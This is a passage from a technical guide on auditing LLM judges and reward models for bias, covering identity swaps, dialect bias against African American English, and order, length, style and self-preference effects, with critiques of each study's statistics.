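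Plausible reasons can make a biased decision harder to spot. For the 140 decisions that flipped in their tests, Basu and Chakraborty used a smaller language model to check whether the reasons given before and after the change meant the same thing. The reasons differed in meaning in 80% of all flips and in 87% of flips after identity swaps. The researchers call these flips "reasoned", as opposed to "spurious". The word "reasoned" is misleading, because only the name or another irrelevant detail had changed. If a hiring judge accepts James for his technical skills and rejects Jamal, who has the same skills, for lack of leadership experience, the new reason doesn't make the decision fairer.

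Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses to test. If a judge marks an essay down for thin evidence, the auditor can add evidence and see whether the mark rises. The paired reasons that Wang and Song collected on HateCheck, where models dismissed attacks on women as personal, should be tested the same way.

### Comparing written verdicts with FiSCo

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed FiSCo (fine-grained semantic comparison) in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* to test whether written responses differ more between groups than within one. They built it for chatbot advice, but it can be applied to a judge's feedback on an essay as follows.

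1. Ask for feedback on the same essay ten times with names from group a and ten times with names from group b.
2. Have an LLM split each comment into separate claims.
3. For every pair of comments, have an LLM decide whether each claim in one comment follows from the other comment, contradicts it, or does neither.
4. Calculate the similarity of the pair as the share of claims that follow from the other comment.
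5. Test whether comments from different groups are less similar than comments from the same group.

In the fourth step, if E claims follow from the other comment, C contradict it and N do neither,

similarity = E / (E + N + C)

Suppose one comment reads "The thesis is clear. The evidence is thin. Add a source", and another reads "The main argument is easy to find. Check your grammar". Of the five claims, the two about the thesis follow from each other despite the different wording, and the other three have no counterpart, so the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. A measure based on shared words would give a score near zero.

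With ten comments per group, there are 100 pairs of comments from different groups and 90 pairs from the same group. The fifth step compares their averages with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two sets are equally spread out:

t = (average between groups − average within groups) / √(s_b²/n_b + s_w²/n_w)

Here s_b and s_w are the standard deviations of the two sets, and n_b and n_w are the numbers of pairs. If the averages are 0.62 between groups and 0.70 within them, and both standard deviations are 0.15, then t is −3.7. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

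That figure overstates the certainty of the result. The test treats the 190 similarities as independent, but they come from only 20 comments. Each comment appears in 19 of the similarities, so one unusual comment can lower many of them at once. A permutation test avoids this problem. The auditor randomly shuffles the 20 comments between the two groups, recalculates the gap, and repeats this about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the groups probably differ.

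Xu and colleagues tested the similarity score and the group comparison separately. On 600 artificial pairs of responses with known correct answers, the similarity score was correct 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the best alternatives. They also had professional annotators decide which of two responses was closer in meaning to a third. In these 383 cases, the score matched the annotators' choice 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative.

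The group comparison did less well. For each of 82 questions, the researchers generated two sets of responses for one persona and a third set for another, and FiSCo was used to identify which two sets were for the same persona. It was correct 70% of the time, compared with 67% for a measure of overlapping phrases. A toxicity measure that returned zero for almost everything was correct 51% of the time, so guessing would presumably achieve 50%.

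The personas were probably also easy to tell apart. In one career question, the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with more than ten years of experience, so good advice for them should differ. The test therefore shows that FiSCo can detect some large differences in content, but not that it can detect subtle bias.

When Xu and colleagues applied FiSCo to nine LLMs, the share of prompts with a significant difference between groups ranged from 5% (Claude 3 Sonnet, for gender) to 37% (Mistral 7B, for race). At a 5% significance level, we would expect about 5% of prompts to show a significant difference by chance, so Claude's result is no evidence of gender bias. The higher figures are harder to interpret because the test overstates significance.

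FiSCo also doesn't identify which group got the better feedback. When it finds a difference, the auditor still has to read the claims that appear mostly in one group's comments.

### Unequal explanations

A judge could also reach the same decision for two people but explain it more fully to one of them. Veldanda tested this by asking five LLMs to justify a decision that had already been made, such as rejecting a job application. Each of the 80 scenarios had two versions with different names or other signs of identity, so the five LLMs produced 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, sentiment and reading level.

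Every measure showed a "significant disparity", with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But the test compared the absolute difference within each pair to zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, and two explanations that aren't worded identically will almost always differ a little in length or sentiment, so the test would probably find a significant disparity even if both names came from the same group. A comparison with same-group pairs would have shown how much of the difference was due to the group.

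Veldanda's signed differences are more informative. On average, explanations to women were 17 words longer than explanations to men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations to Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than explanations to Christians, though this comes from only eight scenarios. The average difference in length between explanations to racial minorities and explanations to White people was 2 words, which was not significant. Four of the 25 signed differences were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one, which is suggestive but far weaker than the headline result.

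The same problem affects Veldanda's test of remedies. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or reading level. Veldanda suggests that these inequalities come from training and need to be fixed there. A simpler explanation is that most of the differences were ordinary variation, which no instruction about fairness would remove.

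Some of the extreme cases are still worrying. Qwen3 32B sometimes gave one person fewer than ten words and the other several detailed paragraphs. Even if this happens equally often to every group, a rejected applicant who gets the short version has little to base an appeal on.

### Labels and natural signals of identity

Few real essays or posts include a statement that the author is Black or uneducated. Readers and models infer identity from names, topics, spelling and phrasing. A judge could ignore an explicit label, perhaps because its developers trained it to, and still be influenced by those signals.

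Mayilvaghanan and colleagues compared the two kinds of cue. When they changed only a call-centre worker's name to suggest another ethnicity, the judges' confidence in their verdicts changed by an average of 4.65 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they also added cultural or linguistic markers, such as a few words of Spanish for a Hispanic worker, the average change was 10.34 points, so an audit that changed only names would have missed more than half of this effect.

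But a judge might react to the added words themselves rather than to the ethnicity they state. To control for this, Basu and Chakraborty replace random words of the same length in the same part of the text and check whether the identity swap flips decisions more often than these random edits do. Auditors need such a control more when the signal of identity is more natural, because natural signals are harder to change without changing anything else.

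A swap also covers only the texts the auditor chose, so Song and colleagues' objection that people from different groups ask different questions still applies.

### When the judgment should change

Some identity changes should alter the judgment. "That's so gay", used as an insult, is offensive, while "That's so straight" is mostly odd. A judge that treated the two alike would be consistent but wrong about one of them. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues raised this problem for toxicity classifiers in 2019. It also arises when the swap changes the author's stated identity. For instance, a moderation judge that knows who is speaking should sometimes change its verdict on a reclaimed slur.

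Young and Matthews did not swap the gender in 22 descriptions that involved pregnancy or conditions of the ovaries, testicles, prostate or cervix. A man with an ovarian complaint, for example, would test how the model handles nonsense. Gender can be medically relevant in less obvious cases too, so some of the flips in judgment on the remaining descriptions may be defensible.

The line is also unclear for some of the labels that Marioriyad and colleagues used. An explanation of a scientific question from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right about facts that the judge can't check, so a preference for newer or expert answers to the factual questions is partly reasonable. A date is not comparable evidence of a story's quality, so Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points is much harder to defend. Basu and Chakraborty's finance results have the same ambiguity, because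 one of their swaps replaces a leading analyst at JP Morgan with a retail investor's blog.

Before running the test, the auditor should decide which identity swaps should leave the judgment unchanged. One way is to show people both versions of a text and ask whether the identity should matter under the judge's policy. If they agree that it shouldn't, the swap can go into the flip rate and net shift. If they agree that it should, the auditor can count an unchanged judgment as an error. The auditor should report disputed swaps separately, with examples, because the result depends on a choice of policy.

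## Testing for bias against dialects

An identity swap that changes only a label can't test for dialect bias, because dialect runs through a text's grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Judges can also treat a name and a dialect in opposite ways. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 LLMs yes-or-no questions about short self-introductions. All 19 called the writer hireable more often when the name was Black instead of White, by an average of 3 percentage points. When the introduction was in African American English instead of Standard American English, all 19 called the writer hireable less often, by about 30 points. Swapping only names would have made the models appear to favour Black applicants.

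### Building the pairs

African American English has its own grammar. (Some researchers call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English, and call the standard variety White Mainstream English.) "He be walking to school", for instance, describes a habit. A translator who writes "He is walking to school" has changed the meaning, and one who replaces a swear word with a milder one has changed the tone. In both cases the judge could be right to score the two versions differently, so the design has to rule this out:

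1. Collect texts that dialect speakers wrote, and write a standard English version of each.
2. Ask other speakers, who haven't seen the judge's scores, whether the two versions match in meaning and tone and whether both sound natural.
3. Write a second version of each text in the original dialect, as a baseline.
4. Have the judge score each version in a separate request, and compare the scores within each pair.
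5. Test separately how often the judge agrees with people in each dialect.

Many studies instead start from standard English and add dialect features by rule, which is cheaper. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, compared this method with rewriting by people. They hired 13 dialect speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems and check each other's work, while people who don't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was lost. LLMs solved fewer of the rewritten problems than of the originals. Adding dialect features by rule also lowered accuracy, but by less.

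Software can help with the second step, but only roughly. *The Dialect Tax* used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Tweets in African American English and their standard English versions had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But replacing 5% of a text's characters at random gave a similarity of 0.96, so the measure depends on spelling as well as meaning and would probably miss a softened insult.

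The baseline in the third step matters more than it may seem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used an LLM to translate 17,479 tweets into standard English and then back into the dialect. Six other LLMs labelled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. To separate dialect bias from translation errors, the study counts only tweets whose label survived the round trip, and whose back-translation native speakers found natural:

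consistency = P(original and standard version get the same label | original and back-translation get the same label)

The results ranged from 0.53 to 0.87, and the paper concludes that dialect changes the label of 13% to 48% of such tweets. But a judge that picked one of the three labels at random would score 0.33, which would make it look more biased than any of the six judges. Comparing the two agreement rates directly is more informative. The first column below gives estimates from the study's figures.

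| Model | Same label for both dialect versions | Same label for dialect and standard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 85% |
| Phi-4 | 95% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 47% |

Llama had the worst consistency score of the six, but it changed its label almost as often when the tweet stayed in the dialect as when it did not, so most of its changes look like noise. Gemma had the best score, but dialect had a much clearer effect on its labels.

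### Score gaps and agreement with people

For scores, the auditor subtracts the dialect version's score from the standard version's in each pair. The usual summary is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With n pairs, the paired t-test is

t = d × √n

and the 95% margin on a small d is about 1.96/√n. That is 0.44 for 20 pairs and 0.04 for 2,000, so a small study can miss a serious bias and a large one can find a significant gap too small to matter.

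Agreement with people needs a separate test, because a uniform penalty on dialect texts doesn't change how the judge ranks them among themselves. Conversely, a judge that scored dialect texts at random around the right average would have no gap and be useless to the people who wrote them. McNemar's test compares accuracy on the same items in both dialects. If the judge is right about b items only in standard English and about c items only in the dialect,

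z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose b is 100 and c is 60 out of 1,000 items. Accuracy is then 4 percentage points lower in the dialect, and z is 3.2, well above the 1.96 needed for significance.

The same two problems occur between languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that LLM judges comparing two answers in the same language were less accurate for African languages than for European ones. When the answers were in different languages, the judges favoured the one in the major language.

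### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. Every model picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was significant for 12 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that gave out the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

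The reference preferences came from the standard English originals, and some labeled an answer as better only because a stronger model had written it. Nobody asked dialect speakers which translated answer was better. The models were right about 78% of the time on the originals, so the whole drop in accuracy could be explained if translation reversed which answer was better in about 7% of the pairs. Changes to grammar and spelling would probably reverse fewer than that, but dialect speakers could check a few hundred pairs to find out.

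The score gaps are harder to interpret because they differed between translated and human-written text. On the translated answers, all 17 models scored standard English higher, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets. On those pairs, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

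One explanation is that the reward models were penalizing clumsy text. Speakers of the dialect rated the text produced by Mire and colleagues' spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are also imperfect evidence, because they are tweets without prompts and developers train reward models to score answers. Distinguishing a penalty for clumsy text from bias against the dialect itself would require answers that speakers wrote to real prompts.

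Mire and colleagues also held the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models still scored the standard English answer higher, with an average d of 0.57, close to the average of 0.62 for prompts in standard English. A chatbot trained on these rewards would therefore learn to steer conversations towards standard English whichever dialect the user writes in.

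Some speakers of a dialect may not mind if a judge marks down a chatbot's replies for using it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a study in which speakers rated chatbots lower the more dialect features the chatbots used. It also cites one in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognize the dialect and when they imitated it. Users should decide which dialect a chatbot uses. The harm is much clearer when a judge marks down a person's own essay or post for its dialect.

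### Gaps that change sign between tasks

*The Dialect Tax*, from August 2026, had more natural texts to work with. It took Lin and colleagues' human rewrites, lightly edited, and gave ten reward models each problem in both dialects, followed by the same correct answer. The gap for a problem is

Δr = reward with the standard English problem − reward with the dialect problem

Eight of the ten models had an average gap significantly different from zero; five favoured standard English and three favoured African American English. The direction differed even between closely related models. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured standard English by 0.41, while one from the same developer, built on the version tuned to follow instructions, favoured African American English by 0.19.

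The direction also depended on the task. These are the averages for all ten models.

| Task | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these gaps except the one for maths were significant. With equal numbers of problems from each task, the overall average would be +0.06, a slight preference for standard English, even though the gap for algorithms is seven times as large and the models preferred the dialect in two of the other tasks. Without the algorithm problems, the average would be −0.06. If algorithm problems made up 12% of the total and the other tasks shared the rest equally, the average would be zero, and an auditor might report that the models were neutral. Ignoring sign, the four gaps average 0.17.

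Averaging over models adds further distortion because models with wider reward scales count for more. None of the four task gaps exceeded 0.25 standard deviations.

The two versions of a problem are also different prompts, so some of these gaps could be arbitrary offsets between prompts that never change which answer wins. Mire and colleagues' test with a fixed prompt avoids this problem but uses less natural text.

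The test of word fragments did use a fixed prompt, which requested the greatest thing ever "in one word or subword". The responses were fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", or only in standard ones, such as "regardless". The dialect fragments scored 0.55 higher on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence that the models are biased toward dialect words, because "regardless" is a poor answer in any dialect.

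### Toxicity judgments across language varieties

An earlier study looked at toxicity in many more dialects. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, started from English statements with human toxicity ratings and produced versions in 60 varieties from 10 language groups, nearly all with translation software or dialect rules. Three small LLMs rated each version from 1 to 5. Faisal and colleagues sorted the ratings into bands and counted a judgment as accurate if it fell into the same band as the human rating. They then computed three kinds of consistency:

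- With humans: the average accuracy across all varieties
- Across languages: 1 − the variance of accuracy across the standard varieties
- Across dialects: 1 − the average absolute difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects

The three models averaged 49.2% for agreement with humans, 99.4% for consistency across languages and 96.2% for consistency across dialects. Agreement with humans was the weakest, and Faisal and colleagues rank consistency across dialects as the second weakest. But the three numbers are on different scales, so the ranking means little. One model, NeMo, ranged in accuracy from 27% in Northern Sotho to 64% in English, yet its consistency across languages was 98.8%. The lowest possible consistency score is 75%, because the score is one minus the variance of a set of proportions, and that variance can't exceed 0.25.

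The dialect score is easier to interpret. NeMo's accuracy was 63.5% on statements in standard English and 59.4% on those in African American English, a gap of 4.1 points. Its average gap across ten English dialects was 3.9 points, which gives a consistency of 96.1%. Aya-23, another of the three, also scored 4.1 points lower on African American English.

A judge can be equally accurate in two dialects and still give different verdicts on the same statements. If it were right about 60 statements out of 100 in each dialect, it would get a perfect consistency score, but it could be right in one dialect and wrong in the other on 80 of the 100. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing verdicts item by item with Cohen's kappa. On a set of maths problems, the kappa between Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts in Telugu and in English was 0.002, which is no better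 than chance.

An accuracy gap also doesn't show whether the judge rates a dialect as too toxic or not toxic enough. Törnberg's study measured the direction, and included newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, 18 of the 19 models called the African American English version toxic more often than the standard version, by 9 percentage points on average. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all judged the same 20 pairs. Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of nine grammatical features. If a few of those versions came out harsher than the originals, they would have shifted every model's results in the same direction.

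Törnberg also put ten texts in mixed dialects into each request, which may have widened the gap. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three LLMs rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 for traits such as politeness and intelligence. The gaps in favour of standard English were mostly small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average d rose by 52%. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompt widened the gaps further for two of the three models. An auditor should therefore test a judge in the format in which it will be used. If an employer uses it to rank applicants, testing it on one text at a time could understate the bias.

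### Whose judgments count as correct

Speakers of African American English wrote or checked the texts in several of these studies, but they didn't provide the judgments needed to tell whether a model's verdicts were right or wrong.

| Study | Source of the dialect text | Human reference for the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | Rules, plus human-written pairs | Preferences between the standard English originals, for the translated pairs only |
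| *The Dialect Tax* | Rewrites by speakers | None for the rewards |
| Faisal and colleagues | Mostly software | Ratings of the English originals |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Tweets | None for sentiment |
| Törnberg | A list of features | None |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Tweets | None |

The results show that many LLMs and reward models respond differently to the same content in African American English, usually but not always to its disadvantage. They don't show which response is right. If raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, as Sap and colleagues found, the score for the standard English version is more reliable. If translation into standard English removed some of the anger, the original's higher toxicity score and the translation's lower one are both correct.

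Some of the tweets may also not be in the dialect. Researchers collected them with software that infers an author's background from location and other data. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated texts for features of African American English, and on average they disagreed that the original tweets in the study contained any. If the pairs barely differ in dialect, the test would make a judge look fairer than it is.

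A gap between dialects also differs from a gap between author groups. Suppose that writing in African American English raises the chance of a wrong flag by 9 percentage points, and that Black users write a third of their acceptable posts in it. Their false positive rate would rise by 3 points on average, by 9 for those who always write in the dialect, and not at all for those who never do. To measure the gap between author groups, an auditor needs real posts by people whose group is known.

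To find out how much of a dialect gap is the judge's error, the auditor can ask speakers to rate both versions with the judge's own instructions, without telling them which version came first. The bias is then the difference between two gaps:

bias = (judge's average for standard − judge's average for dialect) − (speakers' average for standard − speakers' average for dialect)

If the judge scores the dialect versions 0.5 points lower and speakers of the dialect score them 0.1 points lower, the translations account for 0.1 points of the drop and the judge accounts for the other 0.4.

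## Testing for order, length, style and self-preference biases

The order, length and style of the answers can also sway an LLM judge, as can whether the judge wrote one of them. These features are unrelated to any social group, and each of the biases they cause needs its own test.

### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, the auditor shows the judge each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. These are invented results for 100 pairs.

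| Judge's choice | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same answer both times | 70 |
| Whichever answer came first, both times | 20 |
| Whichever answer came second, both times | 10 |

The verdict reversed in 30 of the 100 pairs, with a net lean of 10 points towards the first position. As with identity swaps, the auditor needs both figures. The reversal rate also limits accuracy. If one answer in each pair is better, a judge that reverses its verdict is right in only one of the two orders, so its average accuracy can't exceed 1 − 0.30/2, or 85%.

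Published estimates of position bias vary widely. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) required four judges to each pick a winner in 1,200 pairs of summaries. Swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in five judges, with a net lean toward either position of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

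Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, which is an easy verdict when the texts match word for word. Order affected the same judges more when the answers differed. Soumik also ran real answer pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 32.8% of pairs, which fell to 12.5% with a more detailed prompt. Soumik attributes the fall to fewer disagreements between the two orders.

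Newer judges seem less sensitive to answer order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers switched places. But order probably matters most when two answers are close in quality, so an auditor should test with pairs as close as those the judge will compare in use.

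### Separating bias from inconsistency

Some reversals would happen even if nothing changed. The framework behind the twelve tests by Ye and colleagues, called CALM, therefore uses two rates:

robustness rate = share of verdicts that stay the same after the change

consistency rate = share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets the original prompt again

Ye and colleagues report the two rates side by side, while Lukassen and colleagues subtract the first from the second to get the share of verdicts that the change itself altered. The last column of the table below gives this difference for CALM's order test. The judges are from 2024, so the figures illustrate the method more than they describe current models.

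| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 90.6% | 34.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 92.5% | 14.9 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 83.2% | 91.5% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 points |

Claude 3.5 has the best robustness rate, but order had less effect on GPT-4-Turbo, which often changed its verdict even when the order stayed the same. The difference between how often verdicts change with and without reordering can slightly understate an inconsistent judge's bias, since a random change sometimes reverses one caused by the order.

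Lukassen and colleagues also corrected two weaknesses in CALM's design. CALM always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. It also padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalises padding would have kept choosing the better answer and looked robust. The researchers therefore padded the better answer as well. They call a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above 5 points, so a trivial effect doesn't count as bias just because the sample is large.

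Their main subject was the typed decision model, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The models cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges, so a company might well switch to one and would then need a new audit.

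### Lengthening an answer

A length test compares an answer with a longer version that is no better. Soumik used 50 pairs in which the longer version was about 2.8 times as long but added no facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Net preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
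| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the smaller figures are uncertain. The formula for net shift gives a margin of error of about 0.27 if the judge never calls a tie. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers would be statistically significant only if Claude had called about 80% of the pairs ties.

A control checked whether the judges preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. Each of the five judges preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore favour longer answers both when the extra text is useful and when it is padding.

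The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs. An earlier version of Soumik's analysis counted choices by position, so it overstated the length bias. Putting the longer answer first in exactly half of the pairs avoids the problem.

For a judge that gives scores, the auditor can compare averages before and after the change:

shift = average score of the altered answers − average score of the originals

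In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with seven kinds of change to the answers, including length, tone and fake citations. People checked that the rewrites for length and tone had not altered the quality of the answers. The researchers also found that a judge's internal activations help predict which altered answers will lose at least one point out of ten. The AUC was 0.82 on unfamiliar questions, compared with about 0.63 when predicting from the text alone. Using activations requires access to the model's internals, which most auditors don't have.

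### Changing the format

Soumik's style test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. The net preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Every judge had a larger style bias than position bias, but the position test used identical answers, which exaggerates the difference.

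Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. As a check, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other judges in 73% to 97%. This supports calling the preference a bias, at least for the judges near the top of the range, but two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to separate 57% from 73% with any confidence.

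Other presentation features matter. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* covers *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University. The preprint started from 1,830 cases in which human and model judgments clearly conflicted, and looked for features that might explain the conflict. It then added each feature to answers and counted how often judgments reversed.

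| Feature added | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. The mean for all five features is 16%, not the 28.6% given in the article's subheading, which is the figure for lists alone. The article doesn't report how often verdicts changed when the same answers were judged twice, so some of these reversals may be noise. A focus on implementation could also make an answer more useful, in which case the changed verdict would be correct.

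### Comparing remedies

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including the plain prompt. The table shows how often the verdicts from three of them matched the human labels. "Reasoning" asks the judge to analyse the answers step by step. "Combined" adds a list of criteria, presents the answers in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. MT-Bench contains ordinary pairs of answers, while LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

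| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |

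The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench but hurt three on LLMBar. Much of the harm comes from ties, which always count as wrong because every LLMBar pair has a right answer, whereas a judge that reverses its verdict when the order is swapped is right in one of the two orders. Ties are useful information if a company can accept "too close to call" as a result.

A judge can also agree more with people without becoming less biased. The combined method gave Claude its best result on MT-Bench but raised its style bias from 0.68 to 0.73, while reasoning alone cut that bias to 0.49. To find out whether a remedy has removed a bias, an auditor has to rerun the test for that bias.

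### Searching for unlisted biases

All these tests start from a feature that someone has thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a second LLM, the "teacher", to look for other features.

1. Start with a list of known biases (seven in their study).
2. Have the teacher rewrite the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of them.
3. Have the judge compare the answers and explain its choice.
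4. Where it chose wrongly, ask it to explain its reasoning further.
5. Have the teacher read these explanations, suggest new biases and merge any duplicates.
6. Rewrite the worse answers in a separate test set to exploit each suggested bias, and keep the bias if the judge's error rate rises.
7. Repeat with the longer list.

Across seven small open models, the method kept between 14 and 48 biases per model, including preferences for novelty and for answers that match the source text exactly. The rewrites raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

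The sixth step is too lenient because it counts any rise in the error rate, however small. If a rewrite had no real effect, chance alone would raise the error rate about half the time. The number of biases per model therefore means little, although the average rise of 6.9 points is probably too large to be chance. A stricter auditor would retest each suggestion on new pairs and keep only those whose interval for the rise excludes zero. A neutral rewrite by the same teacher would be a good control, because a larger model may make a bad answer more convincing whatever bias the rewrite targets.

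Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark, on which four of five leading models did no better than guessing. They chose its answers to mislead, so the result doesn't show how often judges fail in ordinary use.

### Self-preference as a group measure

It may seem natural to measure self-preference by counting how often a judge picks its own answer. But a judge that writes better answers than its rivals *should* pick them more often. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve this by reusing equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. The group is "written by the judge", and the true label is "preferred by humans":

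self-preference = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

The two answers in a pair are numbered 0 and 1. Y is the number of the answer people preferred, Y′ the number of the one the judge preferred, and S the number of the one the judge wrote. The first term is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the answer it wrote, and the second is how often it agrees when they prefer the other answer. Here are two invented judges, each comparing 100 pairs.

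| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the judge's own answer | 60 | 80 |
| Judge agrees | 54 | 72 |
| People prefer the other answer | 40 | 20 |
| Judge agrees | 24 | 18 |
| Judge picks its own answer | 70% | 74% |
| Self-preference | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

Judge B picks its own answers more often, yet only Judge A favours itself.

Wataoka and colleagues applied the formula to eight models, using votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's answer, a gap of 0.52. Comparing win rates would have shown a difference of only 2.3 points, because the two kinds of disagreement largely offset each other. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 89.9% of pairs, and people picked it in 87.6%.

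Like any measure based on equal opportunity, this one depends on the labels. Suppose a judge's answers are better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and voters choose the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will prefer the judge's answer in 860 pairs and the other answer in 140, but 95 of those 140 votes are mistakes. A judge that was always right would agree with voters in 855 of the 860 pairs and 45 of the 140, for a self-preference score of 0.67. GPT-4's score of 0.52 could therefore come partly from mistaken votes. Using several raters per pair would reduce the problem, especially where the first vote went against the judge's answer.

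The formula also doesn't explain why a judge prefers its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text the model predicts well, whoever wrote it. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference may largely be a preference for predictable text. They couldn't test this on GPT-4 because its perplexity values were unavailable.

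### Self-preference without human votes

Human votes are expensive, so several studies use other models as the reference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three LLMs. Ye and colleagues divide the score a judge gives its own answers by the score other models give them. GPT-4-Turbo gave its own answers 6.98, which is 9.4% higher than the 6.38 the other models gave them. But a judge that scores all answers generously would get the same result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own medical answers more favourably than other judges did. No physicians rated the answers, so some of those preferences may have been correct.

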